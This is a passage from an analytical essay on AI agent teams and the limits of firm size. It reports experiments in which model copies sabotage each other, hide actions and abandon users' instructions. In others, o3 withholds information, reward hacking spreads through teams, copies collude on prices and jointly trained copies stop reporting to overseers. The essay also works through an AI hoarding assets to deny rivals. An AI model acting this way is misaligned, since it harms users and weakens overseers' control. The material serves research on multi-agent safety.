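| Tasks on a computer's command line | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

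The software results are fairly uncertain because the test had only 51 tasks and each team tried each task once. The fall from 35.3% to 23.5% is a difference of six tasks. But software is hard to divide because one change can break another. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents build a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), extra agents stopped helping once they all ran into the same bug.

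Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size by having between one and 32 agents build the same web applications. They treat about eight agents as the best size because the number of tokens per agent was lowest there. But the total number of tokens kept rising as they added agents, so the smallest team was the most efficient if all the teams built equally good applications. It is unclear whether they did, because this part of the study measured tokens and not quality. The study is therefore weak evidence that eight agents is a natural limit.

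Searching for flaws in software is much easier to divide among agents than building it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents checked each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone on assigned sections of the code.

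With a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But about half of the team's flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Without those, the team found about five per million, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

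Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so an owner could find more flaws by using both methods. The team's agents chose where to search, built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Searching for flaws is close to the best case for a large team, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work.

### What training and newer models have improved

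Some of the losses in these experiments come from the task itself, because even well-trained agents can't start a step that depends on an earlier one until the earlier one is finished. Other losses seem to occur because the models have had little practice working together.

Zarov and colleagues have fairly direct evidence of this. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super started from the same base model as the model they trained, but had no training in their simulated company. When it worked there with eight specialists, it did worse than a single copy on 12 of 16 tests and scored 2.7 points lower on average across all 16. Their own model, which they had trained to work in teams, gained on 12 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points. But Nemotron may have struggled with unfamiliar tools as much as with teamwork, and the researchers didn't have enough computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks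 for comparison.

Training also changed how the teams divided their work. Early on, 71% of opening plans for building software gave each specialist a separate component to write. By the end only 36% did, and about half of the plans had one copy write most of the code while others tested and reviewed it. The software engineer Frederick Brooks recommended a similar arrangement in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why adding people to a software project can slow it down. He compared it to an operation in which one surgeon does the cutting and the others assist.

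The CEO often gave the main builder the title of lead engineer, but unlike the managers in Radner's model, this copy spent little time combining reports and passing them up. It used only 6.5% of its actions for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The others kept up by reading its working record, which they read 15 times as often as each other's. The CEO also read this record and used it as a summary of the whole team's work. Copies can read everything that another copy saw and thought during the day, which a human executive can't do with an engineer, so an AI firm may need fewer of the intermediate messages that cause control loss.

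Newer models are better at combining work even without special training. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. An agent that wanted to change the shared code had to propose the change, and somebody then had to merge it into the main version. With 80 agents, teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. For both models, the fraction of changes they merged fell steeply as teams got larger.

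Two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. This prevents conflicts only as long as the parts of a project can stay separate. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and did a relatively large amount of work on files that several agents shared.

None of the teams produced a good game. The games ran too fast for people to play and had baffling controls, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste. Better coordination got more work into the game but did not make it worth playing. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them CEO, made little difference.

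Anthropic also tested whether agents could pool what they knew. In each trial, four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option. Each copy also knew facts that the others didn't, and combining these would have revealed the right option. The copies discussed the choice and then voted.

Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were right 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from dividing the information, not from the difficulty of the choice. Groups of people make the same mistake. They talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and members either don't mention what only they know or stop pressing it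 once the others seem to agree.

The same problem would arise if one copy saw a customer packing up while another was about to lend that customer money. The results suggest that copies can lose local knowledge even when none has a reason to hide it. But the jump to 85% suggests that much of this loss comes from weaknesses in particular models and can shrink quickly.

It is less clear whether better models gain more or less from teams. Zarov and colleagues report that the larger version of the Google study found smaller gains from coordination when the single agent was stronger. Kim and Liu nevertheless expect better models to increase the need for teams. Scores that R&D World (2026) compiled for a test of finding obscure facts online offer some support for their view. Using a team raised Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5% and the stronger Mythos 5's from 88.0% to 93.3%. Mythos 5 gained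 more despite having less room to improve, but the figures don't separate the effect of teamwork from that of any extra computing.

### Teams of a hundred and of ten thousand

The largest fixed teams with published results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zarov and colleagues. Anthropic gave 24-hour tasks to teams of one to 100 agents. Scores rose with team size, but each additional agent added less than the one before. This could happen even if coordination got no harder, because a team that already scores 60% on a test can't double its score.

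On one task, a team of 100 agents had to translate mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could only send messages, and nobody told them how to organize themselves. About a dozen became deputies between the leader and the rest, or roughly one deputy for every seven remaining agents. On another task, which involved a knowledge base, the same model kept a flat structure. So a model can add a layer of management when a job seems to need one, without being trained to do so.

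OpenAI has used far larger teams. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations for fluid flow. They proved that, in these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

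While working on this problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of one message for every 48,000 tokens. These figures don't show what share of the tokens went to coordination, because each message might have had one reader or thousands.

The cost was small for a result of this importance. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as putting it in the "millions of dollars". Simon Willison calculated on his weblog that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for this problem would cost about $6.5 million.

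Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, who made many of the decisions that a head office would make. They chose the problems and gave different versions of each to different groups, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

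In effect, the researchers practiced selective intervention. Current models could probably make some of these decisions themselves, but this project didn't test that. It therefore shows that 10,000 copies can work productively on one problem, but not whether they can decide which problems deserve that many.

Finding a proof also suits a very large team unusually well, because thousands of agents can fail as long as one group succeeds, and a computer can check the result. An AI that owned 10,000 warehouses would need nearly all of them to run well, though its copies would have less to coordinate if the warehouses were mostly independent.

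According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the team lost to duplicated work and communication. A comparison using equal computing would hardly have been possible, because at 50 tokens per second one agent would need about 82 years to write the team's 130 billion tokens.

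## Do copies of one model pursue one goal?

The case for a very large AI organization assumes that its parts would be perfectly loyal, because copies with the same weights would have the same aims. Several groups of researchers have tested this by observing how copies of one model behave together. Sometimes the copies worked against one another, and sometimes they acted so alike that they all made the same mistake.

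### Copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tried, the copies soon assumed the others were getting in their way on purpose. They undid one another's work, blocked one another's access to the system and hid what they were doing.

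Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one copy shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three copies accepted, though in some of these runs one copy first won by force and then backed down.

Even when copies settle a conflict, some users can be left without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One copy looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor its own language.

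The instructions caused this conflict, not the weights. But an owner with large holdings would have to give its copies different jobs, and those jobs can conflict without anyone noticing. If one copy is told to cut a warehouse's storage costs and another is told never to miss a delivery from it, the first will aim to keep less stock there than the second. The owner could tell both to do whatever is best for the business as a whole, but this works only if they follow that instruction.

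### Copies told to help the group

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of one model almost exactly that instruction, telling each to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate. Each copy earned revenue by completing tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A copy lost nothing by sending a piece, which it also kept. Each copy's best strategy was to request every piece it needed, send every piece that others requested, and submit each task once it was ready. Ten simple programs that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

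To distinguish unwillingness from inability, the researchers also automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table shows the share of those 204 tasks that the copies completed.

| Model | Copies did everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

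OpenAI's o3 did very well when a program answered its requests, so it could ask for information and use it. It did badly when it only had to answer other copies' requests. Of the private notes it wrote while playing, 39% contained plans to withhold information or use it to bargain. The researchers found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

Copies of one model can have something like a principal-agent problem even when they all have the same instructions and gain nothing by holding back. Familiar remedies helped. Spelling out the best strategy raised o3's output by 83%. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled it, to about half of the maximum. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but among the eight studied, the more capable ones did not cooperate noticeably better.

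The copies that Zarov and colleagues trained had more reason to act as a team, because their training had rewarded only the team's result. The researchers then tested them on games they had not been trained on. In a public goods game, players can keep their tokens or put them into a common pool, which grows before the players share it equally. For example, if eight players share a pool that doubles, a player who puts in one token gets back a quarter of a token, but the group as a whole gets back two.

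A copy that cared only about the group's total would contribute all its tokens. Halfway through training, the copies contributed 81% on average. The average then fell to 31% and recovered to about half by the end, roughly its level early in training. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. An owner could therefore get nearly full cooperation from these copies, but would need enforcement, which common aims were supposed to make unnecessary.

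The copies also became worse at a stag hunt, in which eight players each choose between a small, certain reward and a larger one that pays out only if at least six of them choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their written reasoning, the copies mentioned the safety of the certain reward more often but did not become more openly selfish. Two copies can want the same outcome and fail to reach it because neither trusts the other to take the risk.

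### Does it help to know that the other player is a copy?

A copy might cooperate because it expects the other copy to reason the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player who expects the other to make the same choice with probability p can expect 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

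Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Kundu and colleagues prove that if exact copies do reason this way, they will choose whichever option is best for all of them when they all choose it.

Not all the models they tested reasoned this way. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, nearly all of the nine models defected every time. When they told the models that the other player was 100% similar, six cooperated every time, but GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is discouraging for an organization of thousands.

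### When the compliance rate depends on the neighbors

Williamson's model assumes that the compliance rate ᾱ is the same in every layer of a hierarchy. Copies of one model may not fit this assumption any better than people do, even though their weights are identical. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that how well a copy follows a rule can depend heavily on what it sees other copies do.

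Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade agents to write code just to pass that test, but allowed them to report that it was faulty. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. With the same weights and rules, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, but 94% did if it showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

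We can use these two figures to see what might happen in a hierarchy. Suppose each copy sees only the work of the copy directly above it, and the system accepts everything. If a fraction x of the copies in one layer cheat, the fraction in the next layer is

x(next) = 0.04 × (1 − x) + 0.94 × x = 0.04 + 0.9x

In the first layer below an honest owner, 4% of copies cheat. In the eighth layer 23% do, and the share approaches 40% in a very tall hierarchy. An owner who tested copies only alongside honest teammates would find that 96% comply and wrongly expect the same in every layer.

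Cheating can also spread between peers. Vaid linked 256 agents so that each saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 with one warning and to two with a second.

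Replacing an agent with a fresh copy also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new copy took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. This gives some support to Shulman's proposal to replace copies regularly.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each agent sees k examples of the previous agent's work. They found that cheating can grow, persist or die out along the chain. If a small fraction x of the examples are cheats, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the chance that it copies a cheat it has seen, and u the chance that an agent that sees no cheats solves the problem honestly. Among the work that passes the tests, the share of cheats in the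 next round is then roughly

x(next) = (kθ/u) × x

Cheating spreads if kθ is greater than u. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, kθ is 0.5, so cheating dies out if agents can solve 80% of the problems honestly but spreads if they can solve only 30%. Hu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks.

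Cheating also passed from agents that wrote plans to agents that carried them out, much as orders pass down a hierarchy. In some chains, the justifications for cheating became more persuasive from one agent to the next, whereas Bartlett's volunteers garbled the stories they passed along. A bad idea could therefore get further down a hierarchy than the rule against it.

An owner can therefore partly control ᾱ, for example by checking work with hidden tests before accepting it. ᾱ also varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

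### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies in similar situations also tend to make similar choices, even when they have thousands of options. When Anthropic started 30 copies at once on a shared software project, each had to name its own line of work, and 18 chose exactly the same name. In another experiment, copies shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they all tried to get ahead by repeating their requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

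A single copy that used this tactic might have done well. Similarly, if a large owner's copies all sold the same asset or ordered from the same supplier on the same morning, they could spoil a plan that would have worked for one of them.

This similarity also makes copies less useful for checking one another. Suppose N checkers are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. Together they are worth about as much as this many independent checkers:

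N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured correlation of about 0.7 between copies of one model and 0.4 between different models.

| Number of checkers | Worth of copies of one model | Worth of different models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

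The researchers tested groups of up to 40 copies and found that larger groups were no more accurate. These were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower for other models or questions. Training may also make the problem worse. When developers trained models to give answers people prefer, the correlation rose, in one case from 0.47 to 0.75.

Discussion can make copies' answers less varied. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to 30 copies of small models answer questions and then revise their answers. On math problems, 30 copies that each reconsidered alone gave answers about as varied as those of six independent solvers. When the copies could see one another's answers, that number fell below two. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on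 variety.

Adding a review by a different model seems to catch more errors than adding another review by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy plus one by a different model found 57%. Part of the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer, because two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

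Different models aren't fully independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, so this problem may grow as models improve.

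An AI owner is more likely to catch a mistake that all its copies share if it uses a checker with different weights, but it can't assume that the checker has the same aims. It would have to test the checker's loyalty separately and perhaps monitor it, much as a company does with an outside auditor.

### Will better training solve this?

The newest models do much better on some of these tests. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments Claude Opus 5 copied cheats far less often than Opus 4.7. With five examples in view, Opus 4.7 cheated 74% of the time and Opus 5 cheated 16% of the time. The failures in these experiments are therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit. But Anthropic found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Its Mythos models often locked the other copies out before looking for a peaceful solution, and a more capable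 copy can do this sooner.

Training copies together is also new. Zarov and colleagues note that few methods train every agent on the team's reward without estimating each agent's contribution. They used far less computing power than leading AI companies do, and they didn't train on the games they used as tests. A developer could train copies directly on sharing a pool or resolving conflicting orders, and might get much better results.

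But copies that cooperate well with one another may not be serving their owner. Anthropic had between three and eight copies run competing businesses, each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the copies could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices even when they could communicate only through a public list. If an owner assigned copies to check one another, they might also find it easy to collude.

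Zarov and colleagues found a related problem in their jointly trained copies. Throughout training, the copies almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they largely stopped reporting problems to the people overseeing them. In one scenario, the copies could have taken control from a human committee, though none ever did. Early in training, every team in that scenario reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from the halfway point at most 7% did. The researchers suspect this happened because the training didn't reward reporting to anyone outside the team. If so, training copies to succeed together can make them more loyal to the team than to its owner.

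## Does a limit on firm size limit how much one owner can hold?

A warehouse business might run best with 50 sites and get steadily worse beyond that. This would limit the size of the business, but not how much its owner could hold. Someone who wanted 5,000 sites could own a hundred such businesses, each with its own management, and collect their profits. So even if every firm has a best size, an AI would have no reason to stop acquiring firms unless owning many of them brings its own costs.

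### Why doesn't one company own everything?

In *The limits of firms*, a chapter from 1985, Williamson (2014) asks why a large firm can't do whatever many small firms do and improve on it. A company that buys a supplier could use selective intervention, which means letting the supplier run as before and stepping in only when head office can gain by it. It could then do the same with the next supplier it buys.

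Klein (2006) points out in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* that one firm could take on an almost unlimited set of projects this way, each at least as profitable as it would be on its own. Foss (2006) reports in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* that Williamson argued a single firm would then organize all economic activity. No such firm exists, so Williamson looked for the reason selective intervention fails.

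Williamson's answer is that owners can't make a believable promise to leave their units alone. Before the merger, the supplier's managers kept the profit they made, so they had a strong reason to work hard. To preserve that, the new owner lets them keep their division's profit. Williamson lists three problems with this. The managers no longer own the machines, so they may wear them out to raise this year's profit. Head office controls the accounts, so it can move profit to itself by charging the division more for overheads or paying less for its parts. It can also step in for its own benefit and claim to have a good reason.

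Managers who expect head office to take the extra profit they produce will make less effort. Suppose a manager can put in effort worth 6 to raise the division's profit by 10, so that an independent owner would gain 4. A manager who thinks head office will take the extra profit with probability q expects to gain 10(1 − q) − 6, which is positive only if q is below 0.4. If q is higher, the firm loses the improvement, even if head office never meant to take anything.

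An independent supplier can sue a customer for breaking a contract, but Williamson notes that courts do much less to enforce promises between parts of one firm. Large firms therefore tend to weaken the link between pay and profit and rely more on supervision, which adds bureaucracy. In his view, merging is worth these drawbacks mainly when two businesses depend heavily on each other and often have to adapt, for example because one has built equipment that only the other can use.

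Economists haven't settled whether this explanation is enough. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss (2011) calls the claim that firms can't keep growing this way a conjecture, and demonstrating it a puzzle.

### Could an AI keep such a promise?

An AI might not need to make the promise. All three of Williamson's problems arise because owners and managers want different things. A copy of the AI that wanted the highest total profit would put in 6 to gain 10 whichever unit got the credit, so q wouldn't matter. But experiments have found that copies don't always share one goal. A copy that cared only about "my warehouse" would have the same worries as a human manager, and so would any human managers the AI employed.

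Williamson explains the difficulty with the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. If he had told the crew to loosen the ropes when the ship was in danger, and then shouted that he saw danger, they couldn't have told whether he meant it or just wanted to reach the Sirens. An owner that promises to step in only for good reason puts its managers in the same position, because the owner decides what counts as a good reason.

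Odysseus could let a trusted subordinate decide, but Williamson objects that a subordinate may have worse judgment or private interests, and that a committee may take too long. An AI could give the decision to a copy of itself, which would have the same judgment and could answer in seconds. But a copy with the same information will probably want to make the same decision. The AI could withhold some information from the copy, such as how much head office would gain by intervening, so that the copy would have to decide based only on the unit's situation.

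Limited knowledge helps keep human owners from interfering in their firms. A later essay, also titled *More on Selective Intervention*, discusses Oticon, a hearing aid maker that tried a very flat organization and found it hard to sustain because top managers kept the power to intervene. The essay suggests that a steep hierarchy can protect lower units because top managers know too little about them to interfere. Units under an AI that read every record from every site would lose this protection, and the AI might always see something to change. The essay adds that a head office that restrains itself usually has to pass up some real gains.

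Even with perfectly loyal copies, head office has to judge correctly when to step in. Suppose that stepping in would gain 5 in one case out of ten and lose 1 in each of the other nine, and that head office judges each case correctly with probability a. If it steps in whenever it judges that it should, its average gain per case is 0.5a − 0.9(1 − a), which is positive only if a is above about 64%. An AI that knew its accuracy was lower than that could leave every unit alone, so it would gain nothing by combining them but would have no reason to give any of them up.

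### What happened to conglomerates

Conglomerates, companies that own many unrelated businesses, are the closest thing to a test of this question. Williamson traces them to a way of organizing firms that appeared in the 1920s, in which each line of business became a division with its own managers. Top executives no longer had to deal with daily operations, so they could act more like investors, moving money between divisions and adding new ones without having to run them. But he notes that the benefits of owning a new business don't always last, and that conglomerates sometimes sell or spin off what they have bought.

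Williamson mentions one merger that tested the promise directly. When General Motors bought the computer services company EDS, it made an unusual effort to keep EDS's strong incentives. Long disputes followed, partly because EDS disliked the prices General Motors proposed for its services, and the companies had to change the arrangement. Williamson's theory predicts this outcome, but it is only one case.

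Stock prices don't clearly show that conglomerates waste money. In 1995, Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated that diversified US companies were worth 13–15% less than their parts would have been worth as separate firms. But companies that choose to diversify differ from others to begin with. Struggling companies, for example, may be more likely to look for a new business. In 2002, Jose Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia found that the gap shrank, and sometimes reversed, once they accounted for these differences.

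Even a real loss of 15% wouldn't necessarily stop an owner from adding businesses. If a business is worth 100 on its own and 85 inside a conglomerate, a buyer who pays 100 for it loses money. An AI that could build the same business for 60, or seize it, would still gain. If the percentage loss stays the same however many businesses the owner holds, it would slow the owner's growth without setting a maximum.

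### How 678 people hold shares in 7,201 companies

Investment funds manage far more assets per employee than conglomerates do. One of the largest is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil revenue abroad. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gives its value on September 30, 2026 as 22,014 billion kroner, or more than $2 trillion. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, had 678 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Key figures*. They managed shares in 7,201 companies, as well as bonds and buildings, or about 31 billion kroner in assets per employee.

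Managing the fund cost 0.04% of its assets in 2025, while its investments returned 15.1%. The cost was also 0.04% in 2021, when the fund was little more than half as large. Some of that growth came from rising share prices, which don't create extra work, so the figures don't show that managing twice as many companies would cost only twice as much. But there is no sign that management costs are close to stopping the fund from growing.

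The fund can be this cheap to run because it mostly follows an index, a fixed list of shares and bonds, and other people manage the companies it invests in. In the first half of 2026 it voted on 75,757 resolutions at shareholder meetings and held 2,058 meetings with companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. The votes come to more than a hundred per employee, so most companies can't have received much attention.

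The fund pays more where it needs local knowledge. It hires outside firms to choose shares in places such as emerging markets, where they need to know local companies and business conditions. These firms managed about 5% of its assets in 2025, but their fees came to 39% of its management fee. That is about 0.29% of the money they managed, compared with 0.02% for the rest of the fund. The fees seem to have been worth it, since the firms beat the market after costs in 25 of 28 years. Local knowledge therefore cost about 12 times as much as following an index, but still little compared with what the investments earned.

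The fund has done worse with buildings, which it often owns directly. From 2017 to 2025 its unlisted real estate returned 2.75% a year, while the shares and bonds it sold to buy that real estate would have returned 4.89%. Much of the real estate was offices, which did badly for reasons that had little to do with the fund. But the fund's board found that the results were also weak compared with the wider property market. The fund now plans to leave more of the daily management to others and to invest more through outside funds.

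Holding assets this way gives an owner income but not much control. The fund owned 1.5% of the average company, and with some exceptions for real estate it may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one. It depends on other shareholders to watch the managers. An AI could make money the same way with very little management, but it would need more control if it wanted to decide what factories make. Owning all of every company would also remove the market prices that make indexing easy.

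### Do investment funds get worse as they grow?

Funds that try to beat the market are closer to an owner that makes its own decisions. In 2004, Joseph Chen and three co-authors found that the returns of actively managed US funds fell as the funds grew, partly because larger funds' trades affected prices more. A fund that wants $1 million of shares in a small company can buy them at about the current price, but a fund that wants $50 million pushes the price up as it buys. Returns fell most with size in funds that had to buy small companies' shares.

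They thought hierarchy was also part of the cause. A manager working alone can visit a local company and act on an impression that is hard to put into writing. In a larger fund, that manager may have to persuade colleagues who weren't there, and may stop looking for such companies if the colleagues rarely agree.

But returns didn't fall with the size of the fund *family* (all the funds one company runs). This is fairly direct evidence that an owner can avoid a limit on the size of each unit by having many units.

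Other researchers doubt that size reduces returns much, even in a single fund. In *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2010) compared funds that just earned an extra star in the research firm Morningstar's ratings with funds that just missed it. The two groups were nearly identical, but the funds with the extra star attracted more money. If size reduced returns, those funds should have done worse afterward, but Reuter and Zitzewitz found little evidence that they did.

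*Scale and Skill in Active Management* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2014) reports strong evidence that as the active fund industry grew, each fund found it harder to beat the market, because funds were competing for the same bargains. This limit came from a shortage of good investments rather than the difficulty of managing them, so an AI with unlimited attention would face it too.

### When should an owner stop?

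An owner should stop adding units when the next one would cost more to manage than it brings in. Suppose each unit yields 10 and supervising k units costs 0.05k² in total. One more unit adds about 0.1k to the cost, so the owner stops at 100 units. If supervision instead costs 5 per unit, however many there are, the owner never stops.

| Units owned | Profit if supervision costs 0.05k² | Profit if supervision costs 5 per unit |
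|---|---|---|
| 50 | 375 | 250 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 150 | 375 | 750 |
| 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

At 100 units, both owners spend 500 on supervision and earn the same profit, so no one could tell from that year's accounts alone which of them had reached a limit. Below 100 units, the owner with rising costs earns more. So evidence that management is expensive, such as the share of time that teams of AI agents spend on coordination, doesn't show that an owner will stop growing.

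Costs grow like 0.05k² if the owner has to coordinate every pair of units, at about 0.1 per pair. The cost per unit stays constant if each unit needs only its own supervisor. An owner can often choose between the two. Suppose it puts its units into groups of 20, gives each group a separate supervisor that costs 20, and stops coordinating units in different groups. Coordination within a group costs another 20, so each group earns 200 − 40 = 160.

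If head office then spends 0.05g² on overseeing g groups, it stops expanding at 1,600 groups, or 32,000 units, instead of at 100 units. It could expand further by adding another layer. Grouping works only if units in different groups can operate independently, so it suits an owner of scattered warehouses better than the owner of a single railroad, whose trains all use the same tracks.

The yield from each additional unit can also fall, as it does for investment funds. If the kth unit yields 10 − 0.02k and supervising each unit costs 5, the owner stops at 250 units. Cutting the cost of supervision to 1 raises this to 450, and even free supervision raises it only to 500. But an owner that runs short of good investments in one market can look for others, so falling yields limit an AI only if they fall everywhere it could invest.

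### Reasons to own more than it can manage

The stopping rule limits how many units an owner *runs*, but the owner could buy more and leave them idle. If an idle unit is worth 1 as a reserve and costs 0.4 to guard, each one adds 0.6. The owner with rising supervision costs would then run 94 units, because running another would add less than 0.6, and it would keep as many idle units as it could get. So rising management costs can give an AI a reason to stop managing more things but not to stop acquiring them.

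The need for reserves wouldn't usually justify holding very much. If each of 100 machines has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, five spares will cover every failure in about 98% of years, and a tenth spare would almost never be used. An owner that isn't sure what it will need later has a better reason to hold more. *Diversified firms existence and behaviors* argues that owning an asset can be cheaper than renting it repeatedly, because an owner can change how it uses the asset without negotiating each time.

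Keeping things from rivals can justify much larger purchases. Suppose a port would earn an AI nothing, but a competitor that owned it would take 30 from the AI's other businesses. The AI gains 10 by buying the port for 20 and keeping it closed. The value of doing this depends on how much damage the rival could do, not on how many ports the AI can manage. Dai expected similar pressure between countries, because some might nationalize all their productive resources, put them under one AGI, and out-compete countries that refused.

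A similar point applies to an AI that seeks security. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) mentions the fear that a very capable AI might kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten its power. Management costs provide little protection against this, because an AI doesn't have to run a rival's factories if it only wants to stop the rival from using them.

### Reasons to own less

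Idle assets still need guarding, and the cost per unit could fall or rise as an owner's holdings grow. A square field with four times the area needs only twice as much fence. But a thousand small sites need a thousand guards, and an owner that holds a large part of the world's ports will probably attract more thieves, lawsuits and hostile governments than one that holds a single port. If guarding an idle unit cost more than 1 in the earlier example, the AI would keep no idle units.

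Trade lets an AI get steel without owning a steelworks. Suppose an hour of its computing time earns $10 designing chips, and running a farm for an hour would save it $4 on food. It does better to design chips and buy the food, even if it could run the farm better than the farmer does. This reason to trade weakens if computing time becomes so plentiful that the AI can do both. It also depends on the farmer being willing to sell, and on taking the farm by force being more trouble than buying the food.

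Some goals need only limited resources. Suppose k units are worth 1,000 × (1 − e^(−k/100)) to an AI, so that the first unit is worth about 10 and each later one slightly less than the one before. If each unit has a constant management cost of c, the AI stops acquiring more at 100 × ln(10/c) units.

| Management cost per unit | Units if every unit is worth 10 | Units if the goal is soon satisfied |
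|---|---|---|
| 5 | No limit | 69 |
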